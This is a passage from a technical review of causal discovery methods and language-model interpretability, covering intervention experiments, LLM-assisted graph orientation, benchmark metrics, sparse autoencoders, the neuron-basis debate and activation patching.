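In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, with the logarithm rounded down, and the worst case requires that many. For 64 variables, that is 7 experiments instead of 63. If each experiment can randomise at most k variables, and k is less than half of N, the number is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k), or 19 for 64 variables and k = 8. The worst case is a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, so graphs with few arrows may need fewer experiments.

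These figures count experiments, each of which may take many runs, and do not account for how hard it is to randomise half the variables in a real system. Eberhardt and colleagues give gene suppression as an example of manipulating several variables together, but point out that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity.

### When effects cancel

Eberhardt and colleagues' procedure relies on independence tests within each experiment, so effects that cancel can still lead to errors. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler argue in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) that cancellation is common in systems that evolution or engineering has made stable. For example, gene A may affect gene C directly and also have an opposite effect on it through gene B. If the two effects cancel, suppressing A doesn't change C, despite the direct effect.

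Their method uses hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes entirely, as a gene knockout does. It looks only at which variables' distributions change. To see how it handles cancellation, change the third of the X1–X3 equations to X3 = X1 − X2 + N3. Raising X1 by one unit now raises X3 by one directly and lowers it by one through X2, so X3 does not respond at all. PC would delete the line between X1 and X3 and return X1 → X2 ← X3, with one arrow missing and another reversed. The intervention method proceeds in two steps:

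1. Intervene on each variable alone and draw an arrow to everything that changes. Here this gives X1 → X2 and X2 → X3. Wherever a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow as well, in this case X1 → X3. The graph now contains every true arrow and possibly some spurious ones.
2. Test each arrow by setting all the other apparent direct causes of its target, then setting its source too. With X2 held at a chosen value, raising X1 by one unit raises X3 by one unit, so X1 → X3 stays. If X3 had not changed, the algorithm would have removed the arrow.

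The method still needs an assumption, which Mazaheri and colleagues call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. If X affects Y directly, and any other routes from X to Y are blocked by further interventions, intervening on X must change the distribution of Y. Cancellation requires at least two open routes, so it cannot violate this assumption. For linear models, a version based on averages requires only that no single coefficient be too close to zero. The assumption does fail in the example from Kugler and colleagues in which X2 only determines whether a fair coin's value is reversed. Setting X2 never changes the distribution of X3, so the method would miss the arrow from X2 to X3. The method also requires an acyclic graph and causal sufficiency.

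Weakening the faithfulness condition makes the experiments more demanding. For N variables, the number of experiments can grow with the square of N, and some may set as many as N − 1 variables at once. Experiments on single variables cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an added arrow A → C. In both graphs, setting A changes B and C, and setting B changes C. The experimenter must set B alone, then A and B together, and check whether C differs. Someone who accepts the faithfulness condition can avoid setting both variables together by testing whether A and C are independent given B.

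Mazaheri and colleagues simulated 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows each. Their method made about 4 errors per graph, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows, when it could intervene on any number of variables at once and interventions shifted their targets by ten standard deviations of the noise. Two competing methods that also used independence tests made more errors. With shifts of one standard deviation, all the methods did about equally well. When the simulated effects cancelled out, the competing methods made roughly 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The comparison is not quite even, because the new method could select experiments on several variables at once and the others received only single-variable data. Mazaheri and colleagues did not test their method on a real system, citing a lack of datasets with large-scale interventions.

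### Asking an expert or a language model

Outside the laboratory, experiments are often impossible, so an expert must choose among the remaining graphs. Tench and Demeester's method consults an expert when algorithms disagree. They tested the language model gpt-5-nano in that role on five benchmark networks. It gave the right direction for 93.3% of arrows, on average, but was right only 66.4% of the time about whether two variables had any causal relationship. On a network about property investment, it was right about this only 43.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

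Some of these errors may come from the reference networks, because people drew those too. Alarm, a medical monitoring network, has no causal link between a kinked breathing tube and a pulmonary shunt (blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen). Tench and Demeester point out that a language model could reasonably expect one, since a kinked tube impairs ventilation.

*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on a language model. Its method, MosaCD, finds the undirected lines from data, as PC does. For each line, it gives the model the two variables' names and descriptions, along with the relevant independence results, and asks which way the arrow runs. Language models tend to favour the first option listed, so MosaCD presents the options in both orders, repeats each query five times, and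 keeps a direction only if it wins the vote in both orders. It discards directions that contradict the independence tests or create a loop, then uses the rest to orient further lines.

Lyu and colleagues compared methods on 13 benchmark networks with 5 to 76 variables. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of returned arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows returned). MosaCD averaged 0.76, and the next-best method that used a language model averaged 0.66. Without the language model, MosaCD's orientation rules scored 0.53, little better than PC's 0.48.

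Most of the improvement over PC therefore came from the language model, and much of what the model contributed was not in the measurements. Renaming a column from "smoker" to "V7" doesn't change its data, so if the renaming changes the model's answer, the original answer drew on what the model had learned about smoking, mostly from things people wrote. Lyu and colleagues tested this dependence on names by replacing some of the names and descriptions in an insurance network with uninformative ones. The more they replaced, the fewer correct directions the model supplied, although it still supplied few wrong ones.

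An answer of this kind indirectly gives the algorithm a human hypothesis, since people usually proposed it, and perhaps tested it, long before the algorithm ran. Such answers can be very useful in medicine or engineering, where the literature is large. They help much less with a system nobody has written about, or with variables that have no names.

Models may also have memorised the benchmark graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) asked models to reconstruct widely used graphs, and they did well enough to suggest memorisation, though less well on larger graphs. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found less evidence of this. Models could recall few of the variable names in five of six benchmarks, the exception being the Sachs dataset of real protein-signalling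 measurements. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that the benefit of adding a language model did not depend on how recognisable the network was, but the audit was inconclusive, and the recognisability scores also came from a language model.

Lyu and colleagues included three networks released after their model's training data ended. On two of these, MosaCD scored 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.31 and 0.49 for PC. The model cannot have memorised those graphs, but it may well have learned the published science behind them.

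### Scoring a learned graph

F1 is one of several ways to compare a learned graph with the true one. The most common is structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the learned graph into the true one, so a perfect graph scores 0.

SHD counts all mistakes equally, although some matter far more than others for predicting experiments. Suppose the true graph is gas → flame → meat, and two algorithms each make one mistake. One adds a direct arrow from gas to meat, and the other reverses the first arrow, giving gas ← flame → meat. Both graphs have an SHD of 1.

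Kugler and colleagues also use the ancestor adjustment identification distance, which is based on adjustment, or estimating an effect by comparing cases that have the same values of certain other variables. For each ordered pair of variables, we estimate the effect of the first on the second by adjusting for everything upstream of the first in the learned graph. If the second variable is itself upstream of the first, the learned graph implies no effect. The distance counts the pairs for which this procedure is invalid in the true graph.

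The graph with the extra arrow scores 0. It puts the variables in the right order, and a regression can find that the extra arrow has no effect. The graph with the reversed arrow gets three of the six pairs wrong:

- It implies that changing the gas does not affect the flame.
- It adjusts for the flame when estimating the effect of gas on meat, which removes the effect it is meant to measure.
- It treats the association between flame and gas as an effect of the flame on the gas.

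It is right about the effect of the flame on the meat, and about the meat having no effect on either of the others.

Which measure is better depends on the purpose. Adjustment distance matters more for predicting the results of interventions, but someone who wants to know which mechanisms exist should also consider the extra arrow.

### When sorting by variance is enough

All these scores require a known true graph, so researchers usually test algorithms on simulated data. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that the variances in common simulations often reveal the causal order. Suppose A affects B through B = wA + N, where N is independent noise. The variance of B is then w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of N. B therefore varies more than A if the absolute value of w is greater than 1, or if the two variables have equally large noise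 terms, whatever the value of w. In longer chains, variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

Reisach and colleagues call the strength of this pattern varsortability, defined as the share of directed paths on which the last variable has a higher variance than the first, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is about what chance would produce. The Gaussian X1–X3 example has a varsortability of 1. Simulations commonly draw coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in size, so two-thirds of them are greater than 1. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 across Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations.

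Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately trivial method that sorts the variables by variance, regresses each on those before it, and drops unnecessary arrows. On the simulated data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known algorithms that replace the search over separate graphs with a smooth optimisation problem. This is probably because NOTEARS minimises squared prediction error, and explaining a high-variance variable reduces that error most. Early in the search, this favours arrows pointing towards high-variance variables, which are usually the effects in these simulations. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse, and the trivial method did no better than choosing an order at random.

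This result casts doubt on some other tests of robustness. Yi and colleagues ran more than 70,000 experiments with 12 algorithms under eight kinds of violated assumption, including hidden common causes, measurement error and missing data. Smooth-optimisation methods generally performed well, except when the variables were rescaled. The linear simulations drew coefficients from the same range that Reisach and colleagues used, and their basic version gave every variable equal noise. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a variance ordering that the other violations left largely intact.

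Rescaling the variables does not remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain X1 → X2 → X3 with coefficients of 1 and noise of variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 between the first two variables and 0.82 between the last two. Rescaling does not change these correlations, so one can still guess the chain's direction better than chance by assuming that correlations grow along it.

A variance ordering could also exist in nature, and algorithms could then legitimately use it. Kugler and colleagues cite evidence of similar patterns in some real data and suggest treating the ordering as an assumption to argue for or against. On the Sachs protein data, however, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57, and no algorithm showed the consistent advantage seen in simulations. They conclude that current algorithms may do no better than naive baselines on real data.

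### How a benchmark picks the winner

Variance is only one of the choices that affect which method performs best. Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, DirectLiNGAM (a version of LiNGAM) and sorting by variance on simulated linear data with 1,000 observations. Since FLOP returns only an equivalence class, they chose a member of it at random.

They first used random graphs with 50 variables, an average of four direct causes each, and non-Gaussian noise. These conditions satisfy DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, yet FLOP had the lower SHD. Random graphs contain many colliders, so their equivalence classes are small, and drawing a member at random introduced fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM made in estimating the graph from a limited sample.

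They next used chains of 50 variables without colliders. Any variable in such a chain could be the one from which all the arrows run outwards, so the equivalence class has 50 members. FLOP still found the right lines but could only guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM won. Further experiments changed one condition at a time:

| Change to the simulation | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM | Sorting by variance |
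|---|---|---|---|
| More arrows per variable | Gets worse quickly | Stable | Stable |
| Noise closer to Gaussian | Stable | Fails near Gaussian | Stable |
| Larger coefficients, in chains of 20 | Stable | Stable | Improves |

FLOP had trouble with dense graphs partly because the true graph no longer had the best score. Kugler and colleagues suggest that when a variable has many causes, individual partial correlations become small, which brings the data closer to violating the faithfulness condition.

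It is difficult to design a simulation without bias. One recent scheme rescales variables to reduce varsortability, but Kugler and colleagues found that it confines the coefficients to a smaller range in which near-cancellation is more common. They conjecture that every benchmark favours some algorithms, and recommend varying each condition until a method fails. Users would learn more from this than from a single ranking, provided they know roughly which conditions apply to their data.

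### Physical systems with a known graph

Real systems avoid the quirks of simulated data, but few have a causal graph that anyone can check. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two that do. The light tunnel shines a coloured light through two rotating polarisers and measures its intensity before, between and after them. The wind tunnel has two fans, an adjustable hatch, several barometers, a microphone and a speaker. A computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables and 21 of the wind tunnel's 32. It can also collect millions of observations a day.

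Gamella and colleagues derived the graphs from physics and from knowledge of the components, then checked them with randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes later measurements of Y. A missing arrow is less certain, since a small effect could have gone undetected. Causal sufficiency does not hold exactly, because the air pressure outside the chambers affects all the barometers.

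Three algorithms were each tested on a different kind of data. GES used passive observations of the light tunnel, and UT-IGSP used data that included interventions, without information about their targets. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source on the sensors and on the electric current, but had difficulty with the polarisers and with some weak additional lights. The intensity of light passing through two polarisers varies with the squared cosine of the angle between them, so a method that looks for straight-line relationships can easily miss the effect. On time series from the wind tunnel, PCMCI+ did about as well as random guessing, even though the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

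More recent results on the light tunnel are mixed. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) allows curved effects and outperformed its competitors with 200 to 800 observations, but the test included only eight variables and one non-linear effect. Standard tests use a much larger graph, with 38 variables and 57 arrows according to *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026). *CausalArena* (2026) gave several algorithms both observational and interventional data from the tunnel. GIES, a version of GES that can use interventions, had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.42, so it found about 41 of the true arrows and added more than 50 false ones. Its F1 was 0.53, but its SHD of 71 was worse than the 57 an empty graph would score. Two entries with an F1 of zero had an SHD of exactly 57.

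*CausalSteward* (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent that could ask a person questions. The agent asked what some cryptic variable names meant and how the apparatus worked. It found 89% of the true arrows with a false-positive rate of only 4%, but its SHD was 76. Most of the 1,406 ordered pairs of variables have no arrow, so even a low false-positive rate adds dozens of extra ones. Many of the extra arrows involved the tunnel's electronics, and the agent often gave coherent reasons for them. Some may be real effects that the reference graph omits, but only further experiments on the tunnel could show which.

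## Choosing the variables when nobody has named them

All of these algorithms start from a table of variables that someone has already chosen. The builders of the light tunnel decided that brightness was one variable and the angle of a polariser another, which left only the causal links between variables to find. Photographs, text and neural networks don't come with such a table, and their pixels, words and activations rarely make good causal variables as they stand.

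Suppose a camera replaces the grill's log. The flame affects thousands of pixels, but no single pixel represents it, and a pixel that showed the flame may show the meat if someone nudges the camera. Intervening on a pixel by painting it orange would not affect the meat. The gas, the flame and the meat cause the picture, so the causal arrows that matter connect things that are not columns in the data.

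Words are closer to the right level, but one word can stand for several variables. Joshi and colleagues point out that "cold" may refer to a temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. Activations have an advantage over pixels because they affect the network's output and overwriting them is a genuine intervention. But a network's units need not match single concepts, so a researcher with a complete record of the activations still has to decide which combinations to treat as variables.

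### Why the data alone cannot choose

Suppose that two hidden variables determine every photograph: the height of the flame F and the amount of daylight L. They are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on a suitable scale. One pixel has brightness 3F + L and another has F + 2L. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

- U = (F + L)/√2
- V = (L − F)/√2

U and V also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of L and F, which is 0, so they are independent too. In terms of U and V, the first pixel is about 2.83U − 1.41V and the second is 2.12U + 0.71V. Someone who has only the photographs cannot tell whether F and L or U and V produced them. Rotating by any other angle would give another pair that fits equally well.

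Independent component analysis avoids this problem when the hidden variables are not Gaussian, but only if the pixels are weighted sums of them. Real photographs are not so simple, since smoke and shadows combine in complicated ways. If the picture can be any reversible function of the hidden variables, the rotation works for every continuous distribution:

1. Replace each value of F and L with the value at the same percentile of a Gaussian distribution.
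2. Rotate the two Gaussian variables by 45 degrees.
3. Convert the results back to the original scales of F and L, again by percentile.

The new pair has the same joint distribution as F and L, but each new variable depends on both old ones. A function that reverses the three steps and then draws the picture would produce the same photographs. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to recover the hidden variables without additional structure.

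### What causal representation learning adds

Researchers in causal representation learning study what that additional structure could be. They assume that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and look for conditions under which the data determine the variables except for their order and units.

Interventions are the most direct way to rule out the rotation. If someone turns up the gas and the flame rises by one unit, F changes and L does not. In the rotated description, U rises by 0.71 and V falls by 0.71. A method that assumes each intervention changes only one hidden variable can therefore reject U and V without being told which variable changed.

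Other kinds of data can provide similar clues. Two photographs of the same scene, taken before and after a change, show which features changed together. Photographs from several environments can help if, for example, winter alters the daylight but not the flame. A method can also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few hidden variables change at a time or that each influences only a few others.

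Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this for language models, the sparse shift autoencoder. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts, with no labels for what changed, and is trained to account for each difference in activations with as few changes as possible. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to order and scale.

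The guarantee covers only changes that the pairs contain. Suppose that changing a text's sentiment moves the activations by s, and changing its topic moves them by t. If some pairs differ in sentiment and others in topic, the method can separate s from t. If every pair that turns a complaint into praise also changes the topic from restaurants to films, the method can recover only s + t, and it returns one variable that combines sentiment and topic. More pairs of the same kind would not help. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

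Human judgement can therefore enter through the choice of pairs. A researcher who writes pairs that differ only in sentiment has already chosen sentiment as a variable, even if she never labels it for the method. Pairs taken from ordinary text avoid this, but then the variables depend on which concepts vary separately in that text.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use sequences instead of pairs, relying on the order of the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model reads. They assume that the activations at each token are a linear mixture of hidden concepts, and that each concept depends linearly on concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and independent noise. Their training objective assumes non-Gaussian noise because Gaussian noise would allow the rotation.

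Song and colleagues prove that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if the past affects them in sufficiently varied ways and the links between them are sparse. Sparse here means that no concept has a neighbour linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. Three concepts linked to one another and to nothing else would violate this condition. Song and colleagues present the theorem as support for the common belief in interpretability that meaningful concepts have sparse relations. But the theorem assumes sparse relations, so it can't be evidence that a language model has them.

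The number of concepts is another obstacle. According to Song and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind typically handle dozens or hundreds, but a language model may need tens of thousands. They designed their linear method to handle that many.

### What a sparse autoencoder rewards

Sparse autoencoders already work at that scale, and they need neither pairs nor interventions. A researcher collects a large sample of activations x from one layer. For each x, the autoencoder computes a code z, which lists the strength of every feature, and then a reconstruction x̂. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form:

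z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b′

Training sets the numbers in W, D, b and b′. The columns of D are the feature directions, which together make up the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, write the training objective as the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ, a number the researcher chooses, multiplied by the sum of the absolute feature strengths. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

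This objective rewards a short description of the activations, which may differ from the description the network uses. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" with two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its later layers always handle colour and shape separately. When the input is a red triangle, separate features for red and triangle each have strength 1, so their total penalty is 2λ. A single "red triangle" feature pointing between the two directions has strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the activations equally well. If the dictionary has room, training favours adding a "red triangle" feature even though the network never uses the combination.

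Dhor and Chen identify the underlying omission, which is that the training objective depends only on one layer's activations and not on how the network produced them or what it does with them next. The objective also assumes that the network's variables are directions that combine by addition, with only a few active at once, and training returns features even when this assumption is false.

### Do two training runs agree?

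Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often find different features, which should not happen if the features are fixed properties of the network. Dhor and Chen cite several studies in which different starting points and dictionary sizes gave materially different features. Nelson and colleagues report that the evidence on dictionary stability is mixed, since one study found that TopK autoencoders learn fairly stable dictionaries. Even then, the codes are often unstable, so two runs may learn similar features but differ in which ones are active on a given input.

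The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, and that choice affects the features they find. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes, and no size stood out as correct. Some features in a larger dictionary captured information missing from a smaller one, while others were variants of features the smaller one already had.

One dictionary can allow several codes for the same activation. For example, a dictionary might have three features in a plane, pointing right (1, 0), up (0, 1) and diagonally (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) then equals both 2 × right + 1 × up and 1 × right + √2 × diagonal. Each code uses two features, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has the same reconstruction loss with either. More generally, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs the activations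 equally well but uses different features on some inputs.

They then ask which dictionaries avoid this problem, borrowing a condition called restricted isometry from signal processing. For any code z that uses only the features in question, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared strengths, and Dz is the activation that the features produce. If δ is below 1, no set of non-zero strengths can produce an activation of zero. In the example, subtracting the second code from the first gives strengths of 1, 1 and −√2. Their squares add up to 4, but the activation is zero, so the dictionary fails the test. If it had passed, two different codes could not have produced the same activation.

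Checking the condition for every combination of features is impractical, because 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs and vastly more sets of 30. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that come from merging two observed codes. They prove that if the condition holds for these combinations, the dictionary and codes are nearly identifiable, meaning that separate runs would give almost the same result apart from the order and sign of the features. The proof also requires accurate reconstruction and sufficiently varied data, including that no two features always occur together. The same limit applied to sentiment and topic.

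Nelson and colleagues also changed the autoencoder. A standard TopK autoencoder allows only positive feature strengths, so it often learns two opposite features where a single feature that could be positive or negative would do. Their version allows negative strengths, among other changes. It reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard one and gave more consistent results between runs.

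Nelson and colleagues describe this consistency as a prerequisite for finding the true concepts, but it is not sufficient. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same answer every time, but a network need not compute with those directions. Readable features are not sufficient either. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

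Dhor and Chen look for a property that the network does determine. They treat its layers as steps in time and describe the state at each layer with a list of measurements, Ψ. They fit a matrix A that, together with a term for information arriving from other tokens, predicts Ψ at the next layer. The eigenvalues of A indicate how fast certain patterns grow, shrink or oscillate from layer to layer. Replacing the measurements with reversible mixtures of them doesn't change these eigenvalues.

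Under their assumptions, Dhor and Chen prove that these eigenvalues can be recovered from M samples with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. On one language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the measured exponent was −0.506, compared with the predicted −0.5. But the patterns that go with the eigenvalues were hard to interpret. They were also worse than principal components at predicting the effects of disabling parts of a network as it works out who received something in a sentence. Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable objects differ from the legible ones.

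### The case for single neurons

The other option is to learn no new variables. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates attention heads with blocks of neurons called MLPs. Each neuron computes one activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

Neurons differ from the hidden variables behind a photograph because rotating them changes what the layer computes. For example, if two neurons each keep a positive input and replace a negative one with zero, inputs of 1 and −1 give activations of 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, applying the same rule and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead. The neurons' axes are therefore part of the network's function. This means that choosing neurons as variables imposes less than choosing learned features does, but it doesn't guarantee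 that a person can understand them.

For several years, most researchers thought people could not use individual neurons as the variables. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Each pattern is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find these patterns.

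Some of the evidence against neurons came from measuring them in the wrong place, at the output of the MLP, after a matrix has mixed them together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and checked whether the model's preference survived. Using the activations from before the mixing step made the sets about 100 times smaller. When they also ranked the neurons with a better method, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness, so on this task they needed no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model's original computation.

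In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not include the name.

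Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

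To read a neuron's contribution, they used the J-lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words. It measures how small changes at a middle layer affect the output, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and offer a corrected version. The 1% figure depends on the lens as well as on the neurons. A contribution that no word describes well might be hard to classify.

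*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons that seemed relevant to a concept, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Someone still had to name the concept first.

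### How many neurons have one job?

The boldest claims come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, rather than neurons that responded to unrelated things.

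A neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

In Cammarata's own example, a neuron first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, and Cammarata treats such growth as ordinary generalisation, but someone who saw only the first and last stages might count two unrelated jobs. The claim that the neuron has one job therefore depends partly on the judgement of the person or model describing it.

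Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, supply more systematic tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons called experts. Their investigation had three parts:

1. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
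2. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
3. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations, it made up 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

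The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Random passages seldom concern American geography, so that vague description would probably pass the test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The simulation is more demanding because the judge must predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. But it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

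inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the first of these results on 23 open models. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
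|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which one expert is always on, and they left that expert untouched. When it is counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of about 8%. These figures are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, but they mean that anyone who wanted to follow everything a large model does on a single token would have to read hundreds of thousands of neurons.

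inneratom-ai also questions why the experts' neurons look so selective. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends there, and these may already resemble one another. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. The study did not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

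Other researchers are unconvinced for broader reasons. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting by the news site Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the overall picture.

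Neurons may be reasonable variables for some parts of a network, and learned features for others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress concepts in the residual stream, where compression is much more needed, but not in the MLP neurons. This is because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. If this is right, a researcher could read the neurons directly but would still need a method such as a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream, where nothing comparable to neurons determines which directions to treat as variables.

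Cammarata concedes that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that they matter a lot, since a single fact usually depends on many neurons. Attention heads need separate treatment because MLP neurons do only part of a transformer's computation. Even if every neuron were correctly labelled, a researcher would still have to find which neurons and heads together produce a particular behaviour.

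## Finding the part of a network that produces a behaviour

Once researchers have chosen their variables, they can look for the ones that produce a particular behaviour, mainly by overwriting activations and seeing how the output changes. There are far too many possible tests in a language model to run them all, and researchers have to make several decisions before running the first.

### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

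In the indirect-object task, a language model has to name the person who receives something. It reads "After Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to" and should continue with "Anna". A contrasting sentence is the same except that Anna hands over the ticket, so the right continuation is "Tom".

The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers usually measure this behaviour by the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". Suppose this difference is 4 on the first sentence and −4 on the second. A researcher can then patch one attention head in three steps:

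1. Run the model on the second sentence and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the first sentence, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the new logit difference with the original 4.

If the difference falls to 1, the patch has changed it by −3, and the head carries information that helps the model tell the two sentences apart. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this effect as

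S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x is the original sentence, x′ is the contrasting one, M is the head's activation on a given sentence, and Y is the logit difference.

The choice of contrasting sentence limits what the experiment can find. Both sentences about the ticket need a name at the end, so a head that detects this has about the same output on both, and patching it changes almost nothing. Patching the same head might have a large effect if the contrasting sentence ended "it began to".

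The result also depends on which run the researcher patches. Suppose either of two heads can produce "Anna" on its own. Overwriting one head's output in the first run has no effect, because the other head still produces "Anna". But copying one head's output from the first run into the second would bring "Anna" back.

Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros, or with their average over many sentences. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer activations from another sentence, because zeros and averages can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

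### Searching the graph automatically

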